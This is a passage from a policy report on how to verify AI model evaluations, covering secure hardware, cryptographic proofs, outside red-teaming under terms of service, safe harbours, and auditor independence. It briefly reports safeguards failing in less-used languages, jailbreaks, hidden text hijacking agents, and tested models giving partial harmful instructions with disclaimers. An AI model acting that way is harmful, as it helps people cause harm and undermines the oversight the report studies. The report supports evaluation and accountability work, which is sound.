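| Model verifiability | The hardware's report includes hashes of the developer's weights and code. |
| Audit verifiability | The score belongs to an approved version of the evaluator's test. |
| Confidentiality | The developer can't read the prompts, and the evaluator can't read the weights. |
| Transparency | Anyone can see the hashes and rebuild the software that ran the test. |
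| Statelessness | Nothing from one session remains in the machine for the next. |
| Output verifiability | A later user can check that a reply came from the audited model. |

The log could make selective reporting harder. The developer that tested 27 variants on Chatbot Arena would have left 27 entries in the log, and it couldn't have run the test privately first because it wouldn't have had the questions.

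The design must withstand two main kinds of attacker. One controls the network and can intercept, alter or forge messages. The other controls the machine and can copy its memory, return it to an earlier state, or infer secrets from side effects of its operation. Schnabl and colleagues exclude attackers who only block the service, so someone who dislikes a score might still be able to keep it out of the log.

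They built a prototype on Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's version of a TEE, and ran Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a fairly small model with public weights. The hardware had limited memory and no GPU, so they *quantised* the model, storing each weight with fewer digits (four bits). They sent it 500 prompts from each of three tests, covering general knowledge, summarising and toxic replies, and ran the same prompts on ordinary machines. Speed and cost are measured in tokens, the words or parts of words that a model processes.

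| | TEE | Ordinary processor, same number of cores | Ordinary GPU, 16-bit weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost of 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Correct general-knowledge answers | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Similarity of summaries to reference texts | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Toxic replies | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

The TEE cost about 2.2 times as much as the ordinary processor, largely because it needed a bigger machine. Schnabl and colleagues also report a cost 21.7 times that of a GPU, but that ratio matches the ordinary processor's price, and their figures put the TEE at about 48 times the cost of the GPU. Most of the extra cost came from running without a GPU, and they expect a version with a secure GPU to cost perhaps five times as much as ordinary computing.

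Even the slow TEE could handle a small test. It would run 500 prompts, at 200 tokens each, in about 15 hours for under $6, while a GPU would need eight minutes.

Quantising the model is a more serious drawback, because the score then describes a less capable version. In this design, a TEE can certify that the quantised version came from the original, but not that the two are equally dangerous. An evaluator testing for cyberattack skills could miss an ability that only the full model has.

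Schnabl and colleagues also acknowledge that everyone has to trust the hardware's vendor, which is Amazon for their prototype. Running the same audit on several makes of TEE would let the parties rely on the result if at least one machine was sound, but any broken machine could leak the weights or the prompts.

### More parties and larger models

Audits often involve more than two parties. A developer might supply the weights, one institute the prompts, and another the scoring code, and each may want to keep its contribution secret from the others. *Cove* (2026) points out that earlier designs need a custom protocol for each of these audits, so changing the parties or materials means rebuilding the chain of trust.

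*Cove* instead treats each computation as a reusable block with its own remote attestation, and joins the blocks into a longer workflow. The institute that wrote the prompts could, in principle, replace its block without anyone redesigning the rest. The paper applies the method to three tasks, from simplest to most complex: letting a user check the capabilities of the model that is answering, running a confidential benchmark, and carrying out a two-way check of capabilities. An open-source version runs on Intel's TEE through a commercial cloud service, and the team used it to run the confidential benchmark from start to finish. This shows that the approach is feasible, but an audit between parties that distrust one another will be a harder test.

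The other obstacle has been model size. Schnabl and colleagues wrote in 2025 that secure GPUs could not work together, which ruled out the largest models. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) still describes modern language models as too large for the protected memory of a single TEE.

A test by Pour Demain, a policy think tank in Brussels, suggests this barrier is falling. McCann-Sayles and Verma report that Pour Demain ran GLM-5.1, an open-weight model with about 744 billion parameters, on eight secure GPUs. The test included tools that read the model's internal activity, the kind of white-box access that developers are most reluctant to give. The security protections made the work 33% to 38% slower, compared with 5% to 7% for ordinary use of a model.

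The difference comes from having to encrypt traffic between the main processor and the GPUs. A model normally runs from a recorded list of instructions, so the processor and GPUs exchange few messages. The tools that read the model's internals require switching the recording off, which sharply increases the number of messages.

Tinfoil supplied the platform for this test, so it has an interest in the result, and the test put no secrets at risk because the model's weights were already public. Still, a slowdown of about a third is small compared with the cost of a frontier evaluation. For models of this size, developers' reluctance is now probably a bigger obstacle than hardware speed.

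### Commitments and zero-knowledge proofs

People who would rather not trust a chip manufacturer can rely on the mathematics of cryptographic proofs instead. Most such proofs begin with a *commitment*, the digital equivalent of a sealed envelope. The evaluator computes c = Hash(T, r), where T is its set of test prompts and r is a random number, and publishes c. The developer can't work out the prompts from c, and r stops it from guessing a likely set of prompts and checking whether the hash matches. If the two later argue about the test, the evaluator can show T and r to an arbiter, who recomputes c and confirms that nobody changed the prompts after seeing the answers.

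A commitment shows only that the secret has stayed the same. A zero-knowledge proof can show something about its contents. Scaramuzza, Cordeiro Ferreira and colleagues (2025), in *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything*, write the general form as C(x, w) = y. Here x is the public input, y is the public output, w is the secret and C is the computation. A proof about a test score would have these parts:

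- **Public:** the commitments to the weights and to the test, the scoring rule and the score.
- **Hidden:** the weights, the prompts, the model's answers and the random numbers in the commitments.
- **Proved:** some set of weights and some set of prompts match the two commitments, and running one on the other gives exactly this score.

To make the proof, software rewrites the model's calculation as a very long series of additions and multiplications. Some steps, such as replacing every negative number with zero, don't fit this form, so the software checks them against a table of permitted inputs and outputs. It then encodes the record of the calculation as a polynomial and commits to it. Two different polynomials of this kind agree at very few points, so the verifier can catch a false record by checking a handful of points. This is why the regulator could check the proof of an enormous calculation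 quickly.

Whoever makes the proof has to know everything hidden in it. In the running example, either the developer would need the evaluator's prompts or the evaluator would need the developer's weights. The proof hides the prompts and weights from the regulator, but on its own it doesn't solve the mutual privacy problem between the developer and the evaluator.

An evaluator and a developer could combine proofs with *secure multi-party computation*, which lets several parties calculate a joint result without revealing their data. Scaramuzza and colleagues describe one such system, Priveri, which took about 22 seconds on Llama-2-7B, a model with seven billion parameters. Priveri still requires some trust, because it gives only a probabilistic guarantee and depends on the parties not conspiring.

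Full proofs are also slow to produce. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) reports that producing one typically takes at least 1,000 times as much work as the calculation itself. A system called zkLLM needs about 15 minutes for a model with 13 billion parameters, which Jin and colleagues describe as the overhead for a single token. At that rate, proving 500 one-token answers one after another would take more than five days. Frontier models are far larger and give far longer answers, so their proofs would take even longer.

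Scaramuzza and colleagues consider full proofs suitable for on-demand audits, where someone can wait for the answer. Their largest tests used a compact image-recognition model. They treat a proof as evidence for an auditor, who then judges whether a company has complied with the law.

### Checking a random path

Anchuri and colleagues propose a much cheaper method that checks a small random part of the calculation. A neural network consists of layers of units called neurons. Each neuron takes the values of neurons in the layer before it, multiplies each by a weight, adds the results and applies a simple function φ:

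a_j = φ(Σ w_ij · a_i)

Here a_j is the neuron's value, the a_i are its inputs and the w_ij are the weights. Anyone who knows those numbers can check a single neuron with ordinary arithmetic. The method uses this check in four steps.

1. The developer commits to its weights before the test. After each prompt, it also commits to the value of every neuron. It uses a *Merkle tree*, which hashes values in pairs, then hashes the hashes in pairs, until one hash remains. The developer can later reveal a single value and prove that it was in the tree, without revealing the rest.

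2. The verifier picks a random neuron in the final layer. The developer reveals its value, the values feeding into it and the weights between them.

3. The verifier checks the equation, then moves to a random neuron among those that fed into the first one, and repeats the check.

4. This continues back to the input, which the verifier already knows. If any check fails, the verifier rejects the answer.

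Checking isolated neurons worked less well than checking a path from the answer back to the prompt. When Anchuri and colleagues compared models, the discrepancies typically appeared only in the later layers, which a path has to pass through but a random check of single neurons often missed.

This reduces the time to produce a proof from minutes to milliseconds, though the proofs are somewhat larger. In experiments on an image classifier and Llama-2-7B, the test detected every substitute model that behaved very differently from the promised one. It also detected several attempts to forge the neuron values. Repeating the test makes cheating harder to hide. If one check had only a 10% chance of detecting a cheat, the chance that 50 independent checks would all miss it is about 0.5%.

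The guarantee is weaker than a full proof's. The verifier can detect a model whose behaviour differs substantially from the agreed one, a property Anchuri and colleagues call *other-model soundness*. The guarantee doesn't cover a model that behaves much the same except on a few dangerous prompts, the substitution an evaluator of cyberattack skills would fear most. Resistance to cleverer forgeries rests on experiments and a conjecture, so a future attack might succeed.

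The method isn't zero-knowledge either, because every check reveals some of the model's real weights and internal values. A developer might show these to a regulator but probably wouldn't show them to an evaluator it has just met. Anchuri and colleagues suggest ways to hide the values and expect the modified method to remain faster than full proofs.

Jin and colleagues avoid the leak by combining sampling with secure hardware. The developer runs the model at full speed on ordinary machines and commits to the values at certain points. The client later picks random portions, and a TEE recalculates them and reports only whether they match. The TEE needs to hold only one portion of the model at a time, so its limited memory matters much less. The developer learns which portions the client chose only when the audit begins, too late to prepare them specially. Rounding may make the recalculated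 numbers differ slightly, so the check has to allow a small tolerance.

Anchuri and colleagues also describe a method that uses two competing servers. If the servers' answers differ, a referee repeatedly narrows down where their calculations first differ, then checks that step. Halving the range each time would take about 30 rounds for a calculation of a billion steps. The method assumes that at least one server is honest, and a developer would have to give its model's weights to both.

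### What the parties still have to trust

Users of a TEE must place much of their trust in the company that made the chip. Trask and colleagues can rebuild most of their software from public code, but the lowest layers belong to Intel or AMD and are secret. They are somewhat reassured that every customer runs the same version of these layers, so a cloud company can't use them to target one victim. Akkus and Rimac assume that the hardware's guarantees hold. Researchers have broken such guarantees before, as a later section describes.

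The parties also have to trust whoever reviewed the code. A reproducible build shows that the machine is running the published program, but that program may contain a mistake that leaks the prompts. Finding such a mistake takes a specialist, so a small institute without one has to rely on someone else's review and needs a reason to trust the reviewer.

A hash also doesn't prove that a file is what its owner says it is. The hash in the report identifies the weights that the developer loaded, but it doesn't show that the product on sale uses those weights, a separate problem covered in its own section below. Similarly, a hash of the evaluator's file doesn't show that the file contains a test of cyberattack skills.

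A TEE or a proof would verify a score even if the test were only three easy questions, and the developer can't object to prompts that it can't see. The regulator could ask to read the prompts or appoint an expert to do so, but it would still need to know that the expert is competent and that the evaluator is who it claims to be.

Supporters of accreditation think it can resolve those remaining questions, and secure hardware would make evaluators easier to accredit. If a model's weights stay inside a TEE, the evaluator never holds them, so the security of its own computers matters much less. The accreditation body could then focus on whether the evaluator knows how to write a test.

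## Testing without the developer's permission

A developer can refuse to load its model onto a secure machine or to work with an accredited evaluator, and few governments can overrule it yet. Some researchers therefore test without permission, using whatever the public can already access. They publish their methods so that anyone who doubts the result can repeat the test. Defenders of this approach think a repeatable result needs no credential. They also fear that requiring credentials would let developers, and the evaluators developers already know, decide who may criticise.

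### The record of outside critics

*Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) makes an early version of the argument. It points out that journalists, academics, law firms and campaign groups uncovered many of the worst failures of automated systems, while lawmakers concentrated on audits that companies commission and control. NIST, for example, regularly tested face-recognition products but did not compare their accuracy across demographic groups until 2019, after an outside audit called Gender Shades. NIST had privileged access to the products, but without that comparison it had missed that the software was up to 100 times more likely to misidentify Asian and African American people than white men.

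Companies often threatened outsiders who asked such questions. Facebook sent a cease-and-desist letter to New York University researchers studying how it delivers advertisements, and Clearview AI, a face-recognition company, subpoenaed civil-society groups.

Raji and colleagues still support accreditation, provided that journalists, law firms and public interest groups, as well as academics, can obtain it. They are more doubtful about government licences. In the studies they review, changing the licensing requirements for accountants had no meaningful effect on quality, and stricter licensing of dentists did not improve patients' results, while licensing generally tends to reduce the number of people offering a service. This evidence comes from other professions, and Raji and colleagues call their survey selective. It supports keeping the entry requirements for evaluators low, but it does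 not show that evaluators need no credentials.

### What an uninvited evaluator can establish

With a paid API account, the evaluator in the running example could send its cyberattack prompts today. The answers would show what an attacker with the same account could get with the safety filters in place. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) describes how researchers working on released systems found that safeguards can fail in less widely used languages and that customers can remove them through a developer's own retraining service. However, sending the prompts through the API would expose them to the developer.

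If the weights are public, the evaluator can download them and keep its prompts private. It can also read and alter the model's internal activity, which developers rarely allow under contract, and nobody can suspend its account during the test.

A third kind of work uses only public documents. Adan and colleagues describe a Kenyan critique of HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical knowledge. The critics read the published documentation, without running any models, and objected that the test favored expert opinion over stronger evidence, gave too little attention to tropical diseases, and assumed Western clinical practice.

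The three routes answer the six questions from the start of this report to different degrees.

| Question | Paid API account | Open weights | Public documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is each party who it claims to be? | The evaluator can confirm that it has reached the developer's server. | A hash identifies the file, if the developer publishes one. | The developer's own website identifies the source. |
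| Is the evaluator competent, independent and secure? | Readers judge competence from the published method. | Same | Same |
| Is the tested model the one in use? | Usually, though the developer can change it without notice | Only where people run that file unaltered | No |
| Was the agreed test run? | Others can repeat it while the model remains available. | Others can repeat it on the same file. | Readers can check the reasoning only. |
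| Is the result reported in full? | The developer can't cut anything, but the evaluator can. | Same | Gaps in the developer's own reporting may show. |
| Does it hold after an update? | The evaluator has to test again. | It holds for that file but not for a successor. | No |

Security hardly matters on any of these routes, because the evaluator holds none of the developer's secrets. Repeating the evaluator's tests over an API is not fully reliable, since the model behind it may have changed (a later section covers statistical tests for detecting such changes). It also requires the evaluator to publish its prompts, which spoils them for later tests.

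### A government test of two downloaded models

Governments use open weights too. In February 2025 an international network of government AI safety institutes tested Mistral Large, from the French company Mistral, and Google's Gemma 2 27B. Both models have public weights, so the institutes didn't have to ask either company for access.

According to Adan and colleagues, the institutes discussed which harms to test for and prepared more than 6,000 translated prompts in ten languages. Singapore's institute ran the tests on its own platform. An AI model scored the answers, and human annotators checked the scores. Japan and Australia also ran independent tests.

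The two models' results in Kiswahili differed by up to 31 percentage points, and the models sometimes gave partial instructions for causing harm alongside a disclaimer. The automated scorer disagreed with the human reviewers more than 5% of the time in six of the ten languages, including Japanese, where it disagreed 18.9% of the time. A regulator could take both findings seriously without trusting Mistral or Google, but it would learn nothing about the models that either company keeps closed.

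### Lawsuits and suspended accounts

Many developers forbid this kind of testing in their terms of service. Longpre and colleagues found that the terms of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and others prohibited *jailbreaks*, prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards. In the United States, a developer could also sue under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which covers unauthorised access to computers, or under copyright law, which forbids bypassing technical protections. When the *New York Times* sued OpenAI, OpenAI tried to have the case dismissed by alleging that the newspaper's research into its model amounted to hacking.

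Nobody knows how many of these terms a court would enforce. Henderson and Lemley (2025) argue that many should be unenforceable, partly because they chill good-faith research. They accept that this would leave developers with fewer tools against misuse, and would prefer that legislators define the bad uses of AI. For now, researchers have to read each company's terms. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Davidson, Muir and colleagues, 2026) compared five providers' terms from November 2025 and found substantial variation, so a researcher comparing several models may have to follow several sets of rules.

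Developers can suspend a researcher's account without going to court. Longpre and colleagues report that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney have suspended accounts during public-interest research. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, repeatedly suspended an artist who had shown that the generator reproduced copyrighted material. The artist, who co-wrote the paper, lost money on each subscription. For most of the other cases, they withhold details to protect the researchers. Their broader account comes from informal discussions among colleagues, which leave out anyone too worried to start testing. They report that some researchers choose milder tests to avoid trouble, which would mean that outsiders examine the most dangerous abilities least.

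Developers still reserve the power to suspend users' access. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, has a machine-written summary of Anthropic's usage policy from 12 November 2026. According to the summary, Anthropic may warn users or throttle, limit, suspend or terminate their access if it suspects a violation.

### Safe harbours and what developers have adopted

Longpre and colleagues ask developers for two promises. Under a *legal safe harbour*, the developer would not sue anyone who does good-faith research and follows published rules. Researchers would have to report flaws promptly, keep the details confidential for an agreed period (usually 90 days) and leave other people's data alone. Under a *technical safe harbour*, the developer would try not to penalise researchers' accounts, would offer an appeal and would restore access after a mistake.

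The legal promise depends on what researchers do, not who they are, so it fits the case against credentials. Researchers justify their conduct afterwards, if a dispute arises. Longpre and colleagues insist that the company must not be the only judge of whether a researcher acted in good faith. At the time, Meta and Anthropic reserved the sole right to judge this.

Accounts are harder to protect. A developer that sees hundreds of cyberattack prompts has to decide quickly whether they come from a researcher or a criminal. Longpre and colleagues suggest that universities or non-profits could vet researchers and take responsibility for any misuse. Researchers would then need a credential again, but it would come from the organization that vetted them instead of the developer.

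Developers have done more to protect researchers from lawsuits than from account suspensions. After reading a draft of the proposal, OpenAI extended its existing safe harbour from security research to some research on model safety. In January 2026, HackerOne, which runs *bug bounties* (schemes that pay outsiders for reporting flaws), announced its *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement*, a standard promise that any organisation can adopt (HackerOne, 2026). A company that adopts it exempts good-faith research from conflicting parts of its terms and promises not to sue or report the researcher, even for bypassing technical protections. The statement binds only the companies that adopt it, and it provides neither an appeal against suspension nor an outside judge of good faith.

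CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have generally kept tighter control. Anthropic, for example, asks researchers in its disclosure terms to coordinate with it on when they publish a vulnerability.

Both companies also pay for certain findings. In March 2026 OpenAI (2026) opened a public bounty for safety problems, such as hidden text that hijacks a user's AI agent at least half the time. It excludes jailbreaks, although OpenAI sometimes runs private campaigns on subjects such as biological risk. Anthropic has offered a bounty for jailbreaks that could enable misuse involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear material, but new testers had to apply for an invitation. Outsiders therefore have the least freedom to test the abilities that would most worry a regulator.

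### Researcher access with an identity check

Developers filter out many cyberattack requests from ordinary accounts, so the evaluator in the example might mostly test the filters and learn little about the model. Some developers now relax those filters for people who identify themselves, which gives evaluators an option between an ordinary account and a negotiated contract.

Anthropic runs a Cyber Verification Program with three tiers, called Defense, Red Team and Specialized Access. It asks applicants for identity details, a description of their security work and a statement that they have the security controls their tier requires. *Identity verification on Claude* names an outside company, Persona, as Anthropic's partner for identity checks. Independent researchers can get only Defense Access, which covers work such as analysing malware and confirming vulnerabilities. The Red Team tier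 covers authorised attacks on a client's systems.

OpenAI's equivalent is Daybreak. Individual applicants must be at least 18, and OpenAI considers their identity, the intended use, the risk and whether they can strengthen cybersecurity more widely when deciding whether to approve them. Its eligibility checks also include stronger account security and hardware security keys, which are small physical devices used for logging in.

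A newcomer can apply to either programme without knowing anyone at the company, which is an advantage over contract work. But the developer decides which purposes are acceptable and can withdraw the credential it issues. Both programmes mainly serve people who defend computer systems, so the application form may not suit an evaluator who wants to know whether the model helps attackers. In July 2026 Anthropic also required participants to turn on data retention, so it would have stored any prompts the evaluator wanted to keep secret. Any report should state which kind of account the evaluator used, because a model with relaxed filters behaves differently from the one ordinary customers get.

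### Who has the means to test

An evaluator who needs nobody's permission may still lack the resources to run a test. Adan and colleagues distinguish two kinds of control over an evaluation. *Design authority* is the power to decide what to test and how to score it. *Infrastructure authority* is control of the computing power, data, money and model access the test depends on. They applied this distinction to twelve African evaluation projects from November 2022 to December 2025.

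- In four projects, outside institutions controlled the infrastructure and most or all of the design, while Africans typically contributed data, translation or a share of the tasks.
- In five, Africans designed the work but had no infrastructure of their own.
- In three, Africans led the design and held at least partial control of the infrastructure.

Only two projects reached what Adan and colleagues call high independence. Sunbird AI in Uganda used about 20 hours of grant-funded time on high-end processors to study speech recognition. A group of South African universities analysed the sentiment of tweets on their own computers and paid cloud services. Both tested models they had trained or adapted themselves, so neither needed anything from a frontier developer. Uhura, a benchmark in six African languages, was only partly independent. It tested closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic and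 relied on free credits from OpenAI, where several of its authors worked.

Evaluators cannot safely rely on a developer's research credits to support criticism it did not invite. Adan and colleagues found that OpenAI's and Anthropic's research access programmes are tied to single projects, require a new application each time and have no public rules on what researchers may publish. An evaluator whose next application is refused could lose its means of testing even if its account stays open.

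Money is only part of the problem. One European study of fetal ultrasound scans from five African countries ran on a single consumer graphics card, yet the African hospitals had no documented part in the design or analysis. In the institutes' July 2025 test of AI agents, Kenya wrote ten tasks on fraud and phishing, which Singapore ran and scored within its own framework. Automated scorers disagreed with human reviewers most often in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, and the people best placed to notice the errors had little control over the scoring. Canada, a rich country, has no recorded model runs in any of the exercises either.

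Adan and colleagues acknowledge that the reports may omit work by junior partners, and that their definition of independence already includes the ability to run tests. Their finding that independence follows infrastructure is therefore partly true by definition. Still, in the cases they studied, control of the design alone never produced more than partial independence. They recommend that each participant in a joint test have direct access to the model and lead at least one part. They also recommend that developers offer renewable access lasting several years.

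### What outsiders cannot reach

Developers can object that uninvited evaluators can test a product only from the outside and only after its release. None of the African benchmarking projects documented access to an unreleased model or to the internals of a proprietary one. Longpre and colleagues note that when a closed system refuses a prompt, an outsider has trouble telling whether a filter caught the prompt, the model declined or the interface cut off the answer. Customers also couldn't have seen the messages that METR read when it investigated OpenAI's agents.

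Defenders reply that outsiders check claims that insiders have reasons not to check. Raji and colleagues report that after Facebook said it would stop discriminating in job and housing advertisements, repeated outside audits showed that it was still doing so. They also note that Google dismissed researchers who had criticised large language models and blocked them from publishing. Even METR said that wanting future invitations had affected how it drafted its report. An uninvited evaluator has no invitation to lose, though it may risk losing an account or free credits.

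The reply works well for claims about released products. Suppose a developer says that its model refuses to help with cyberattacks. One counterexample that others can repeat disproves the claim, even if it comes from an unknown evaluator. But if that evaluator reports that several hundred prompts all failed to get the model's help, the model may be safe or the prompts may have been poor. To decide which, the regulator needs to know how good the evaluator is, which accreditation is meant to establish.

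## Whether auditors chosen and paid by developers report truthfully

Accreditation can show a regulator that an evaluator knows how to test a model, but not whether it will report bad news about the company that chose and pays it. A strict evaluator may not get a second contract, while a lenient one can expect more work from that developer and from others that hear about it. The best evidence on how much this incentive matters comes from factories in India.

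### Certified auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required yearly environmental audits of factories with a high potential to pollute. Each factory hires an auditor, who visits three times a year, samples its air and water emissions, and reports to the factory and the state's pollution regulator. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) describe a two-year experiment they ran on this audit market with the regulator.

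These auditors already had credentials. The regulator certified every audit team, required degrees in subjects such as chemistry and environmental engineering, and recertified teams every two years. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify anyone who filed inaccurate reports.

Plants that reported paying for an audit had paid about 24,000 rupees on average. A proper audit of a typical textile plant cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

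The researchers took 473 plants and put about half of them, chosen at random, under new rules:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
3. Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditor's readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. These *back-checks* used the same methods, and the colleges never audited such plants themselves.
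4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

The other plants kept hiring their own auditors. Late in the second year, the researchers back-checked a sample of those plants too, without warning the auditors.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, while the back-checks found that 59% did. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' figures were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the back-check figures. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit.

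The new rules made such false reports about 80% less likely but didn't end them. Under these rules, 39% of the auditors' particle readings still fell just below the limit, compared with 14% of the back-checks.

About six months after the last audit, plants under the new rules also polluted less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the regulator's harshest penalties. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the difference, and the estimate shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations when the researchers capped the most extreme readings.

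Nine audit firms in the first year and 15 in the second worked under both sets of rules at once. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit when working under the new rules. The auditors' skill and character therefore cannot explain the result, and a harder certification exam would probably have achieved little.

### From factories to language models

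Duflo and colleagues caution that their findings may not apply to other sectors. They also tested the four changes as a package, so they can't tell how much each one contributed, though two results offer clues. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began, and auditors became more accurate at plants under the old rules if they had recently had a back-check at one.

The researchers argue that random assignment, fixed fees and back-checks depend on one another. Back-checks give auditors only a weak incentive to report truthfully if a plant can still choose a lenient auditor. A plant can add a bribe to a fixed fee if nobody checks the readings. Random assignment is not enough if the fee doesn't cover the cost of measuring.

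The auditors and back-checkers in Gujarat measured the same pollutants with the same equipment and compared the readings with a legal limit. But two honest AI evaluators who write their own cyberattack prompts may get quite different results from the same model, so a mismatch would not show that either had lied. Gujarat's regulator also had a record of acting on violations, and in the year before the study it had cut off water or electricity to about a tenth of the plants. Truthful reports on AI models might change developers' behaviour much less if nobody penalises bad results.

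AI evaluators could face stronger or weaker pressure to report favorably than auditors did in Gujarat. There are only a few frontier developers, so losing one client costs an evaluator far more than losing one textile plant costs an auditor. But Gujarat's regulator barely read the audits, while rivals and critics read published reports on frontier models closely, and an invented result could ruin an evaluator. Being chosen and paid by developers probably biases AI evaluators in the same direction as the Gujarat auditors, but nobody has measured how large the bias is in AI.

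### Credit ratings and Enron

Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks packaged loans into securities and paid credit rating agencies, which had official government recognition, to grade them. Keller Scholl, an independent policy analyst, writes in *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* that if an agency's employee thought a package did not deserve the top grade, AAA, the bank went to a more compliant competitor. Scholl thinks it would have made no sense for the agencies to be stricter, because they would have lost business at once, while the penalties for leniency were years away.

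Two studies that Duflo and colleagues cite give this account some statistical support. Griffin and Tang (2011) found that one agency's internal surveillance team judged bundled debts more accurately than the team that dealt with the business side. The gap between the teams' judgements predicted later downgrades. Strobl and Xia (2011) compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more where the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake.

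The energy company Enron collapsed in the early 2000s after a large accounting fraud. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had also been earning millions in consulting fees from Enron. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, write that Andersen ignored signs of fraud to avoid upsetting a valuable client.

Andersen's other clients then left, so losing its reputation can badly damage an auditor's business. But by then Enron's workers and investors had already lost their money. Scholl adds that governments have since avoided closing large accounting firms because so few remain. The accountants for FTX, the failed cryptocurrency exchange, were fined just $745,000.

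These histories are weaker evidence than the experiment, because nobody can rerun 2008 with a different way of paying for ratings, and Andersen is a single firm. But they do show that a famous name and a long record don't protect an auditor from a client's influence, which the experiment could not show because it studied small audit firms in Gujarat.

### How evaluators earn their money and their access

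Some AI evaluators now have substantial funds that don't come from developers' fees. CNBC (2026) reports that METR announced about $71 million in commitments over six months, compared with total contributions of $13.6 million in 2024. Vals AI, a for-profit company that tests models on industry-specific tasks, announced a $40 million funding round in August 2026. By contrast, Anthropic pays directly for Accenture's embedded evaluators. Anthropic said it does so because the work is important and urgent, and that in the long term the money should come from "pooled or government sources".

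METR took no fee from OpenAI for the Hugging Face investigation, but it still faces the "soft pressure" that Rif Saurous described to California senators. He said METR needs the laboratories to "want to continue to work with us", CalMatters reports. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the California legislator behind AB 1405, says in Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* that evaluators have told her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in."

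An evaluator has little to gain by admitting this, so the statements are credible. They suggest that access can influence an evaluator as much as money can, and a developer can withhold access from an evaluator it has never paid. They don't show that any evaluator has changed a finding.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also depend on what a developer's staff will tell them. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* reports that OpenAI dismissed the safety researchers Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang on 1 October 2026. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact for METR's investigation, and Balesni had also worked on the Hugging Face case.

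Korbak says OpenAI told him only verbally why it fired him. "I was fired because of the way I communicated with METR," he wrote in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He added that talking to METR was his job. In KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), Balesni says the company told him it no longer trusted him because he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property and denies sharing any. Wang says OpenAI cited her access to an executive's email. She says she had once needed the access for work and had been unable to get IT to remove it.

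OpenAI denies that it dismissed anyone for raising safety concerns. It said in a 9 October statement, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, that an investigation found all three researchers had violated clear policies on sensitive information. The company told NPR that they did so more than once and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that OpenAI suspected the three of leaking its internal model designs to an outside safety researcher. Security staff asked them to unlock their personal phones and found that some had set messages to disappear.

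Outsiders can't yet tell which account is right. OpenAI has published no evidence, and METR declined to comment to NPR. A developer has a legitimate interest in stopping leaks of its designs, and would find it hard to give evaluators wide access if staff ignored the limits. But whatever the reason for the dismissals, they may make employees more cautious. In The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*, Wang worries that employees "will be too afraid to tell the auditors what's really going on".

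An evaluator who wants to know why a developer ignored a warning may have only the developer's employees to ask, even if a public body assigned and paid the evaluator. Gujarat's auditors could sample a plant's wastewater without relying on its workers to talk. California's advisers want to extend whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees. Clear written rules about what employees may share would also help. Under an agreement announced in October 2026, Anthropic staff should share information with METR except in certain categories, such as model architectures. That month OpenAI said it had run a pilot with embedded researchers from METR and Redwood Research. METR said that OpenAI had redacted some of the findings it could share.

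### Scholl and Freedman on a market for auditors

Andrew Freedman's organisation, Fathom, wants the government to set safety outcomes and license IVOs to check whether developers achieve them. As Scholl describes the plan, developers that chose to take part would need certification from a licensed IVO and would gain partial protection from liability. An IVO that failed to ensure the required outcomes could lose its licence.

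Freedman argues that this would separate technical questions from political ones. IVOs would "insulate the facts" from the "coercive choices" of politics, in phrases Scholl quotes. Freedman would use the licence to address conflicts of interest. He told CNBC that without government oversight, evaluators could come to depend on the large laboratories for revenue and "start rubber-stamping stuff" to stay in favour. He thinks companies will find it very difficult to work out these arrangements on their own but should practise in the meantime.

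Scholl expects licensed evaluators to behave much the same way. He argues that once the government has set a minimum, IVOs will meet it as quickly and cheaply as possible because their clients want that. Customers often correct this problem in other markets, since someone buying a building doesn't want it to burn down. But AI customers may see light oversight as a benefit, partly because much of the potential harm would fall on other people. An IVO that refuses to certify a model also loses income, while the penalty for a lenient certificate may come years later or not at all.

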